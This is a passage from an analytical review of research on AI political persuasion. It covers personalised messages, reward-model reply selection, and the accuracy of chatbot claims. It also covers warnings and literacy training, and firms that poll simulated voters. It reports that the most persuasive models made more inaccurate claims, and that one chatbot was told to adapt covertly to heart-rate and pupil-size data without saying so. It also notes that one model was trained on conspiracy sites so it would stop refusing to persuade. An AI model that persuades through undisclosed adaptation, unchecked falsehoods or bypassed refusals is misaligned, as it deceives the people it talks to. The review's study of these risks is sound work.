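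Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, tested whether political ads are more persuasive when they match a personality trait, openness to experience. In four British studies, one with 440 participants and three with about 800 each, people rated ten ads and answered questions about their openness. They rated real Facebook ads as more persuasive when the ad's style suited their openness. When ChatGPT rewrote the ads to suit people high or low in openness, the effect was less than half as large. With the older GPT-3, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

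Simchon and colleagues estimate that fitting an ad to personality would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than a typical mismatch would. "Persuade" here means that a person's rating of the ad would rise past the middle of a five-point scale, not that they would change their mind about the policy, let alone their vote.

### Conversations with and without personal data

The most widely quoted figure on personalised persuasion comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people had short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age and politics. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties, and the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after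 the debate were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent.

Those figures compare GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so they combine the benefit of the data with any benefit of using GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as significant, but they later corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). In the corrected results, the data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the difference was not statistically significant.

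If half of GPT-4's opponents would have come to agree with it more without any personal data, the best estimate is that using the data would raise this share to about 60%, but the interval runs from 49% to 69%. The experiment was too small to show whether the personal data helped.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) still treated the larger figure, 81.2%, as the effect of personalisation when they chose the sample size for *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. Their formula converts that figure to a difference of 0.33 standard deviations. The 48.7% that belongs to the personal data converts to about 0.22, which takes more than twice as many participants to detect.

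Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring and conversation in two American experiments, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on teachers' political views in the classroom. A language model argued against each person's existing opinion using a general message, a message customised to their demographic and political traits, or a conversation in one of two styles. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and willingness to vote for a candidate who held the position the model argued for by a similar amount, but the customised message did no better than the general one.

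Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had a sample large enough to detect one. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Conversations in which the model tried to persuade them lasted nine minutes on average.

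The team tried several ways of using personal data. The simplest gave the model the person's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. Others added nine facts, including age, ideology and party, and used all this to train either the persuader or a reward model that chose its replies. Across all the methods, personal data added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the three experiments added more than one point. The average condition moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data accounted for roughly a twentieth of the effect.

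This result is compatible with the null result from Argyle and colleagues. The smallest effect their study could detect was 1.5 points, so detecting an effect of 0.43 points would have required about (1.5 / 0.43)² = 12 times as many participants.

### Why the results seem to conflict

| Experiment | What people saw | Compared with | Outcome | Difference from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Video ad | Best single ad | Support for a policy | 70% more effect, using one trait |
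| Hackenburg and Margetts | Written message | General message | Agreement | 1.37 points less, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues | Messages matched to ideology | Mismatched messages | Ratings and stated donations | About $2 in $100 |
| Simchon and colleagues | Ads | Ads that fit less well | Ratings | Small gain |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | GPT-4 without personal data | Agreement | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
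| Argyle and colleagues | Written message | General message | Attitude | None detected |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Models without personal data | Agreement | 0.43 points |

Much of the disagreement comes from what personalised messages are compared with. Matz and colleagues and Simchon and colleagues compared messages that fit the person with messages that didn't, so the differences they found include the harm done by a bad fit as well as the benefit of a good one. A bad fit can make a message much less effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), which tested donation appeals, messages personalised to the wrong person raised less money than general ones in both experiments, while correctly personalised messages beat general ones in only one.

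A campaign with a poor model of the woman therefore risks more than wasted effort. As a rough guide, take the 0.43 points that real personal data added in conversation. Set against it the 3.08 points by which Hackenburg and Margetts's wrongly targeted messages fell short of their general ones. If p is the share of voters whom the campaign describes correctly, tailoring breaks even when

p × 0.43 = (1 − p) × 3.08

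which gives p = 0.88. The two numbers come from different kinds of experiment, and an honest mistake about one trait would probably do less damage than a deliberately false profile. But a campaign that describes a third of its voters wrongly would very likely do better with one message for everyone.

The format matters because a chatbot learns about people by talking to them. If the woman says that her rent has gone up twice this year, the next reply can address rent, whether or not the chatbot has her file. So even the conversations without personal data were somewhat tailored, and the 0.43 points measure what a file adds to what people reveal anyway. In a text message the campaign has only the file, so the file could help more, but it didn't help in the written-message experiments by Argyle's team and by Hackenburg and Margetts.

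Researchers also disagree about whether a conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from GPT-4o, and 52% more than one from GPT-4.5. This may be because the exchanges in Hackenburg's British study were longer, whereas participants in Argyle's American study spent at most a few minutes with the material.

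The personal data differed as well, ranging from one personality trait to a person's own account of their opinion. A persuader learns much more about the issue from that account than from a voter file, yet using it still added less than a point. Argyle and colleagues allow that some hard-to-obtain fact about people might make a bigger difference. A two-hour interview like those in the Stanford simulations might contain such a fact, but nobody has shown that it does.

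Some of the experiments asked people how persuasive a message was, while others measured whether it changed their opinions. Simchon and colleagues defend ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions, but that correlation leaves more than four fifths of the variance unexplained. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that ratings rarely track real effects, and criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on them when it assessed how persuasive its o1 model was. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similar gaps in studies of charity chatbots, where emotional language and a distinct personality changed people's trust but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

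The experiments that deserve the most weight compared how tailored and general messages affected people's opinions. All but one put the benefit of tailoring between zero and one point. The exception, in which Tappin's team matched finished ads to a single trait, matters because many campaigns would choose among finished ads. Its result supports sending Democrats and Republicans different ads much more than it supports simulating 200,000 people.

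### Training on real reactions

Hackenburg and colleagues got a larger gain from a reward model. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. A campaign does the same when it ranks drafts on a simulated voter, except that these predictions came from a model trained on real changes of opinion.

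The reward model added 2.32 points, about five times as much as personal data did, with two open models whose builders had not already tuned them for conversation. A small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. With commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average, and it added nothing in one of the two experiments where it was used.

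The difference is consistent with the selection formula, in which the gain depends on how much the candidates vary. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write much the same reply each time, so the reward model has less to choose from. They also think the gain could have been larger if the reward model had chosen between different persuasion strategies instead of between replies that followed the same one.

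Some of the benefit may count as tailoring, because the reward model's input included what the person had said in the conversation. But the model was trained on data from tens of thousands of other people, and adding the person's own profile changed little. On this evidence, a campaign that could afford either data on individual voters or experiments on a large sample, but not both, would do better with the experiments.

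Other kinds of training have had mixed results. Training the open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added an insignificant 0.26 points. Dalmiere and colleagues found nearly the reverse in a study of 835 Americans who read short texts on ten political issues. Training on persuasive arguments made a model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, and further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added only 0.03.

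In one study, GPT-4's personalised texts changed readers' opinions no more than a neutral text did. All the models' texts were personalised, so the experiment cannot show whether personalising helped or hurt. The study started with a model trained on conspiracy websites so that it would stop refusing requests to persuade, and an ordinary model might have had less to gain from good examples.

### Against campaign ads, and from opinions to actions

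General messages are also getting better, which makes them harder for tailored ones to beat. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Only one of its 12 estimates involved personalisation, and it came from the debates of Salvi and colleagues.

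Chen, Kalla and colleagues likewise found in early 2025 that chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. Newer models are more persuasive than the ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models on 12,988 people in August 2025. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition was 20.3 points higher after a conversation with a chatbot than among people who saw an unrelated video. A human advocate's campaign video raised support by 13.5 points.

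On the minimum wage, the chatbots raised opposition to an increase by 13.6 points. A technical fault had blanked out the human video, so the researchers estimated its likely effect, 5.9 points, from an earlier experiment. All four models beat the human ads on both issues, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a similar advantage over skilled people in live discussion.

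The comparison with ads is a fair test of what a campaign could buy, but it doesn't show which makes better arguments, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds while a typical chatbot wrote over 600 words across a seven-turn conversation. Some of the chatbot's advantage may come from having more time. The researchers also didn't give the models a file on each participant, so these large effects are not evidence that simulating individuals makes messages more persuasive. They suggest that a campaign could persuade more people by getting them to talk to a good general chatbot than by texting them a fitted message, provided they were willing to talk.

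Most of these experiments measure only opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could also get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a chatbot urged some participants to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, while a control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

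The chatbots raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also raised the amount of participants' bonuses that went to the organisation behind the petition, but by only eight pence per person. Voting or volunteering takes more effort than signing a petition, which takes a couple of minutes.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few points, neither figure rules out a moderate relationship; by the usual approximation, the second is compatible with anything from −0.6 to nearly 0.8. Even so, we can't safely assume that a message chosen because it changes a simulated voter's opinion will also get the real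 voter to the polls.

The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and won signatures mainly among people who did. This fits the deflationary prediction that campaigns gain more from mobilising their supporters than from changing minds. But the gain need not be small, since a persuader who can get a sympathetic tenant to act may matter more in a council race than one who can shift a hostile homeowner by two points. The experiments compared general strategies, so they do not show whether tailoring helps to produce action.

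### From paid surveys to real voters

The effects last longer than the deflationary view predicts. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from their first *Levers* experiment again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Chen, Kalla and colleagues followed up 3,412 people five weeks after a chatbot conversation or a three-minute human video about immigration. The chatbot's effect had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206 on a five-point scale, about 57% of its original size, and the video's effect had lasted about as well.

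A campaign that started a month before polling day could therefore expect a good part of the change to last. But neither team had the other side reply in the meantime, as a rival candidate would. Both teams also measured how much of the whole effect lasted, without separating out the part due to tailoring. If that part fades at the same rate, the 0.43 points would fall to about 0.17 after a month.

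Getting people to pay attention is a bigger obstacle. Participants in these experiments were paid to read a message or talk to a chatbot, whereas the woman can delete the campaign's text without opening it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues use the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that nearly all the research on AI concerns acceptance. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same criticism of work on ads and propaganda. The total effect is roughly

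people reached × effect per person reached

and a campaign can often change the number of people more easily than the effect.

Suppose a campaign invites 100,000 voters to chat with its AI, and 2,000 accept. If the conversation raises support by 13 points, the campaign gains 260 supporters. Using personal data to make the conversation 5% more effective would add 13 supporters, while getting another 1,000 voters to chat would add 130. Tailoring would have to make the conversation 50% more effective to produce the same gain as those extra voters. The participation figures in this example are invented.

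Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 using traditional methods. If tailoring brought a 5% improvement and the personal data were free, the chatbot's cost would fall to $46 to $70. They add that traditional campaigning is much easier to expand, because a campaign can always buy more advertising but can't as easily find more people who want to discuss immigration with a chatbot.

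Tailoring a message might make people more likely to read it. A tenant may open a message headed "Your rent" and ignore one headed "Our plan for the city", even if both would persuade her equally if she read them. Experiments that pay everyone to read cannot measure this benefit, which leaves a gap in the evidence against tailoring. However, a campaign could find the better heading without simulating any tenants, by sending two versions to a few thousand of them.

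Evidence from real campaigns is scarcer and less encouraging for persuaders. Comparing places with more and less advertising helps little, because campaigns buy ads where the race is close, and those places differ in other ways. Randomised field experiments avoid this problem. Those on digital advertising in presidential elections suggest that even large campaigns only modestly change which side's supporters turn out. Hewitt and colleagues estimated far smaller effects in the field than in surveys.

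Simchon and colleagues cite an exception, research in which microtargeted Facebook ads increased turnout in close contests over issues that voters cared deeply about. A council race fought over rents could be such a contest. Voters also know less about council candidates than about presidential ones, which may leave more room for persuasion. But the Facebook ads went to groups of people, so the finding isn't evidence that a separate message for each voter would have done better.

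Campaigns also find it hard to improve their targeting as they go. David Rand, who worked with Tappin on the video ads, told MIT News that a company selling widgets through Facebook soon learns who bought one and can adjust its ads. A party has to rely on indirect signs such as clicks and donations, and the petition experiments give some reason to doubt that a message that succeeds on one outcome will succeed on another.

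### A test nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have used personal simulations to choose messages and then sent those messages to the people simulated. Claims that personal simulation helps persuade people are therefore inferences from research on other methods.

Three studies come fairly close to testing whether simulating a person helps persuade them. Han and colleagues predicted how individual smokers would rate messages, but did not test whether the chosen messages changed anyone's smoking. Tappin and colleagues sent people ads that a model had picked for them, but the model was given at most four of their traits. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a reward model each person's opinion, reasons and background, and used it to choose replies for that person. The model predicted how far the person's opinion would move rather than simulating their answers, and its advantage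 over a version without the personal data was under one point.

A simulation may also poorly predict what would change the real person's mind. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers asked people and their simulations to consider the other side of an issue, and the simulations' attitudes changed less. Slight differences in how the task was worded could explain this. If they don't, a campaign testing messages on simulations might discard an argument that would have persuaded the real voter.

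A randomised test could compare the message each person's own simulation ranked highest with the message that works best on average. It would be more informative with a third group, who receive the message ranked highest by a stranger's simulation. If messages chosen by people's own simulations beat those chosen by strangers' simulations but not the best average message, the simulations would reflect something specific to each person, but a campaign would have no reason to use them.

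Such a test need not be enormous. Suppose that people's opinions after reading a message, once researchers allow for their opinions beforehand, vary with a standard deviation of 15 points on a 100-point scale. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d points between two groups, each group needs about

n = 16 × (15 / d)²

people. A gain of 0.43 points would take about 19,500 people per group, all of whom would have to supply enough data for a good simulation. A gain of 3 points, which would seriously damage the deflationary view, would take only 400. The Stanford team already has detailed interviews with 1,052 people, nearly enough for all three groups.

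## Do tuned messages persuade by giving reasons, and can people resist them?

Critics and defenders of voter simulation can agree that a tuned message raises the woman's support for a rent cap by two points and still disagree about whether it manipulated her. If she changed her mind because the message gave her facts to weigh, defenders can call it ordinary persuasion. Critics who think manipulation damages reasoning have to show that the message worked some other way. Critics who think manipulation is hidden influence would expect the message to lose some of its effect once she knew what the campaign was doing.

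Experiments can test both claims. They are less useful for testing Klenk's account, because whether a campaign cares about giving voters good reasons is a fact about the campaign. But the accuracy of its messages is some evidence of how much it cares.

### Many facts, some of them false

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight persuasion strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which puts a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the plain instruction. So did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judging and exchanges personal stories.

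Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that their developers had already tuned.

These results favour the ordinary-persuasion view, since honest persuaders are supposed to supply evidence. But the researchers randomised the strategies rather than the number of claims, so something else about fact-heavy conversations, such as a confident tone, may explain part of the effect.

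The team also had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Of these methods, the reward model is the closest to tuning messages on a simulated voter. It lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the open models that it made more persuasive.

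The most persuasive combinations of model and method made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A person talking to one of the most persuasive combinations would therefore see about 6.6 inaccurate claims instead of 0.9, but also about 15.5 accurate ones instead of 4.7.

The false claims do not seem to be why people changed their minds. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive.

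If falsehood is only a by-product, these models don't fit Noggle's 1996 account well, in which a manipulator tries to give people false beliefs. They fit Klenk's account much better. Someone who selects replies for their effect without checking them can spread falsehoods that don't help to persuade.

Whether 22 claims amount to 22 reasons depends partly on how well the listener can assess them. In a conversation of average length, nine minutes, she would have about 25 seconds for each claim, including the time to write her own replies. *Online Political Microtargeting* lists more efficient use of voters' limited attention as a possible benefit of targeting, but a stream of claims that nobody has time to check has the opposite effect.

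A listener who cannot check the claims may treat their number as evidence. By Bayes' rule, it should change her mind only as far as a correct position would produce more claims than an incorrect one:

new odds = old odds × P(22 claims | correct) / P(22 claims | incorrect)

When a neighbour can list 22 facts in favour of a rent cap, this ratio may be well above 1, because most people would struggle to find that many for a bad policy. A language model can argue fluently for whichever side it is told to support, so the ratio is probably close to 1. If the woman is impressed anyway, she is relying on an assumption that usually holds but fails here. Susser and colleagues describe manipulation as working this way. But the experiments don't show how much people weighed the individual claims and how much the sheer number impressed them.

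A single campaign text has room for two or three claims at most, so these results apply mainly to chatbots. The woman could check every claim in a text, but the bigger problem would be what the campaign left out.

### Persuading people without working out what they think

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that centers on withholding information. A persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals, which differ in their effects on three things the listener may care about. The persuader knows all the effects, but the listener knows only some. The persuader can win by revealing two particular facts and withholding others, even though the listener would choose a different proposal if they knew everything.

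In half of the games, the persuader could see what the listener knew and wanted, and in the rest the persuader had to ask or guess. The table shows how often the listener chose the persuader's proposal when the persuader was a person and when it was o3, an OpenAI model from 2025.

| Listener | o3, listener's mind hidden | o3, listener's mind shown | Person, listener's mind hidden | Person, listener's mind shown |
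|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Program with assigned preferences** | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| **Person with assigned preferences** | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| **Person with their own preferences** | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

The program responded only to relevant facts and gave no information unless asked, so a persuader who couldn't see its preferences had to discover them and plan accordingly. In that condition, o3 did no better than chance. With real people whose preferences it couldn't see, it succeeded about half the time, although it rarely asked what those preferences were. When people had their own preferences, o3 stated about five facts per game and asked what the listener knew or wanted 0.6 times on average. Human persuaders stated about half as many facts and asked twice as often.

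Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their mental states. This weakens the comparison Cohen's account invites between manipulating a person and operating a mechanism. In these games o3 acted more like someone listing all the available information. Its listeners also don't seem to have reasoned badly. People with assigned preferences almost never chose a worse proposal than the program would have with the same information, and 19% of the time they chose a better one.

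But listeners in the game are also in the same position as the voters who hear from Mitchell's politician Peter. They can reason well from two true facts and still choose a proposal they would reject if they knew the rest. Evidence that tuned messages contain facts therefore cannot settle the dispute about manipulation.

The condition in which o3 was shown the listener's state of mind also gives a rough idea of what an accurate simulation might add. When listeners used their own preferences, this information raised o3's success rate from 43% to 94%, but the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers relaxed their rules for excluding games. When listeners were assigned preferences, the rise from 51% to 66% could be due to chance.

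Personal data added much less in the *Levers* experiments than in the game, possibly because most of it was less relevant. In the game, o3 had information about what the listener knew and wanted that bore on the exact question they had to decide. A voter file contains almost none of this information, so a simulation would have to predict it.

### Adapting to signals the listener does not know about

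Hidden influence is easier to study when researchers can switch it on and off. *Sensed but Not Told* describes a study in which 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset with built-in sensors and each held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received data on the person's heart rate and pupil size, and instructions to infer their state, adapt its tone and not mention that it was doing so. Participants learned about the sensing halfway through the session.

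Before they knew, they rated the adapting chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Over the whole study, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 adapted conversations and 12 of 46 ordinary ones. (The researchers left out three conversations with people who had started exactly in the middle of the scale.)

This comes close to what Susser and colleagues call manipulation, because participants did not know about the influence and could not easily have discovered it. They still could not see it after being told. One participant said of the chatbot's use of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The study gives less support to the view that manipulation bypasses or damages reasoning. The adapted replies were still arguments, though fewer of them included a question, and the results do not show that participants reasoned worse.

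The study also can't show that the signals themselves mattered. The ordinary chatbot had neither the data nor the instruction to think about the listener's state, and the instruction alone may have changed the other chatbot's style. Giving a chatbot the same instruction but a stranger's heart rate would have separated the two effects.

After participants learned about the sensing, the rated advantage of the adapting chatbot fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, which may be no advantage. There was no comparable sign that their opinions had become harder to change. Disclosure may therefore change what people think of a persuader more than it changes how much they are persuaded. But all participants learned about the sensing at the same point, so some of the drop could come from the order of the conversations, and 24 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

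### Telling discernment from suspicion

If a warning makes people harder to persuade, they may have become better at judging messages, or they may just believe less of everything. Researchers can tell the difference only if they test both sound and misleading messages, as in this invented example.

| | Shift after a sound message | Shift after a misleading message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
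| **No warning** | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| **More suspicious** | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| **More discerning** | 6 points | 1 point | 5 points |

The suspicious voter is now less likely to be misled, but good reasons also persuade her only half as much. On most accounts of autonomy, this leaves her worse off overall, because governing one's own choices includes being able to respond to good reasons. Few experiments on resistance have included both misleading messages and messages that give good reasons.

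### Warnings about tailored ads

*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants. The participants had unusually high or low scores for openness to experience, and each saw 15 real political ads from Facebook. Five ads didn't suit the person's score and ten did. For five of those ten, a pop-up warned that the ad might be the result of microtargeting.

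People rated the ads that suited them 0.15 to 0.22 points higher on a five-point scale. The warning lowered those ratings by 0.03 points in each of the first two studies and 0.06 in the third, and only the third drop was statistically significant. Carrella and colleagues consider all three drops too small to matter because they fall below a threshold of about 0.13 points.

That threshold is not much smaller than the advantage of targeting, so by a similar standard the advantage would also be close to negligible. Pooling the three studies gives a drop of about 0.04 points from an advantage of about 0.18, so the warning may have removed roughly a quarter of a small effect. Jongepier and Wieland expected a clear warning to make this kind of targeting fail, but on this evidence it mostly does not.

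The studies measured ratings rather than changes of opinion, which limits what they show about manipulation. A reader who prefers a plain style can reasonably still like a plainly written ad after learning why she received it. Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad suited them. Participants hardly became more suspicious, and the studies did not test whether they became more discerning.

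An earlier experiment did test one kind of discernment. Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*, showed women ten beauty ads, half written for extraverts and half for introverts, and asked which ones targeted their own personality. Women who had first completed a questionnaire on extraversion and seen their score were right 90% of the time. The control group, who had answered questions about their attitude to technology, were right 64% of the time. In a second experiment, completing the questionnaire helped even when participants didn't see their score, but just reading a description of extraversion didn't help.

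This makes the targeting less hidden, which should matter to anyone who accepts Susser and colleagues' account. But recognising that an ad suits you is different from judging whether it gives you a good reason. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also did not measure whether the women who spotted more of the ads were harder to persuade.

### Warnings and training about AI

A warning about a chatbot's motives had a much larger effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked with a language model instructed to change their views. The topic was housing policy in one study and one of 15 political questions in the other. Some participants first read a warning that such models may have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue selectively.

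The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% on average (95% interval 37% to 60%). This may understate how much it reduced persuasion. The model usually argued against people's initial answers, and people who give a strong answer tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the change in the unwarned group was therefore probably not due to persuasion. In the second study, an additional warning that named the side the model would take was not detectably more effective than the general one.

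These results are the best support here for the view that the influence is partly hidden. People normally expect a chatbot to inform them, and correcting that expectation removed about half of the effect. But warned participants may have rejected good arguments as well as bad ones, and some may have reported less change because they didn't want to seem easily led, so the results don't show that half of the effect was manipulation.

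Orchinik and Rand point out that trust in generative AI hardly fell, so the warning did not make people suspicious of AI in general. They leave to future research whether it made people more discerning within the conversation. It may not have, since the reduction in persuasion did not detectably vary across topics or between factual and emotional appeals, and a discerning listener would presumably have discounted some arguments more than others. But the estimates for individual topics were imprecise, so real differences could have gone unnoticed.

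This warning and the pop-up may have had different effects because they told people different things. People already know that a political ad is trying to persuade them, so learning that it was tailored adds little. The woman in the housing example also knows that the text comes from a campaign, so a label saying that software chose it for her might do about as little as the pop-up. A label on a chatbot that seems neutral could do much more.

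Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested training instead of a warning. Some participants spent about 15 minutes playing a language model going through three stages of training, with examples of how models can persuade and manipulate. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 people then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, or recommended a hotel. They knew they would not have to pay.

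The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the training. If half of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. The sample was small, and the interval runs from 4% to 65% lower odds.

Unlike the studies of warnings, this one included acceptable as well as malicious persuasion, and success rates fell for both. Fan and colleagues accept that the training seems to have built general resistance, but they also see signs of discernment. Among participants who agreed to pay, trained ones gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the malicious chatbot ($43 against $61). Trained participants also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful. This evidence is only suggestive, because the payment figures compare small groups of people whom the chatbot had already persuaded.

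OpenAI reported that GPT-4o succeeded up to 57% of the time in the malicious task when another AI played the target, but it succeeded 32% of the time with Fan and colleagues' untrained participants. A campaign that tests such appeals on a simulated voter may therefore overestimate how easily people are persuaded.

### What people think of AI in campaigns

Voters may also object to AI outreach before they have received any. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that opposed their view on that issue and wanted to talk with people like them. The campaign aimed either to inform or to persuade, and used either a human or a chatbot.

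| Change on a seven-point scale | Persuading instead of informing, US / UK | Chatbot instead of human, US / UK |
|---|---|---|
| **Perceived threat to freedom** | +0.87 / +0.79 | +0.19 / +0.27 |
| **Acceptability** | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
| **Wish to avoid future contact** | +0.42 / +0.56 | +0.38 / +0.50 |
| **Willingness to take part** | −0.18 (not significant) / −0.23 | No detectable change |

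The attempt to persuade made people feel their freedom was threatened much more than the use of a chatbot did. Defenders who say that simulation only continues what campaigns have always done can cite this result, since people also dislike it when a human campaigner tries to change their minds. Critics can point out that using a chatbot reduced acceptability about as much as trying to persuade did.

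Yet people were no less willing to take part when they expected a chatbot, so their disapproval might not lead them to avoid one. They also disapproved of chatbots intended only to inform. Participants had no actual message to judge, so their disapproval reflects suspicion of the practice rather than discernment.

Surveys find similar disapproval. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports from three studies of over 7,600 Americans that people generally dislike AI in campaigns. In Verasight's poll of 1,000 people, *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 73.7% said campaigns should always have to disclose using AI to write or edit messages, and 3.5% said they should never have to. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues cite surveys from several countries in which people across the political spectrum objected to opaque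 targeting based on sensitive traits.

What people accept also depends on how researchers ask. Carrella and colleagues describe an "acceptability gap", in which people find personalised content more acceptable than the collection and use of the personal data it relies on. The woman might be happy to get a text about rent but still object to the model that selected it.

Labarre and Christoffersen's *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two American surveys in which people who thought they had seen more AI-generated campaign material had less confidence in the election results. Seeing such material may reduce confidence, but people who already distrust elections may also be quicker to suspect that what they see is fake.

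These attitudes don't show whether campaigns undermine anyone's autonomy. A voter can disapprove of a practice that has no effect on her, or approve of one that manipulates her without her knowledge. Frankfurt's account does give weight to what people endorse, but it concerns the voter's own view of the desire that moves her, which a majority of poll respondents cannot decide for her.

Attitudes matter more directly to Susser and colleagues' account, which depends on what people ordinarily assume about a message. A useful survey would therefore ask whether voters expect campaigns to test messages on models of them, because asking whether they would like to know about it does not reveal what they assume.

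The demand for disclosure does help critics show that a campaign intends to hide its influence, as that account requires. If a campaign has seen polls in which about three quarters of people want to be told, and still decides not to tell them, it can hardly claim the hiding was unintentional.

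## What campaigns do with simulated voters, and which rules apply

Campaigns and consultants have started to poll simulated voters, and every use that reporters have documented involves a synthetic population. No public account shows a campaign modelling a named voter, testing drafts on the model, and sending that voter the draft that did best. The lack of such accounts is weak evidence that it never happens, because sellers of AI tools say their clients prefer to keep quiet about using them. Few laws deal with that kind of testing, since most regulate the data a campaign collects or the message it delivers.

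### What suppliers sell and what campaigns use

The best-known supplier is Aaru, a New York company founded in 2024 by three teenagers, one of them 15. Chua (2024), in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, reported that Aaru used census and other demographic data to create thousands of artificial voters with hundreds of personality traits each, then fed them news that such people might read. According to The Express Tribune, Aaru predicted the result of a New York congressional primary almost exactly. It then forecast that Kamala Harris would win the presidency. Mendoza (2024), in *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, reported that Aaru got most of its predictions for that election wrong.

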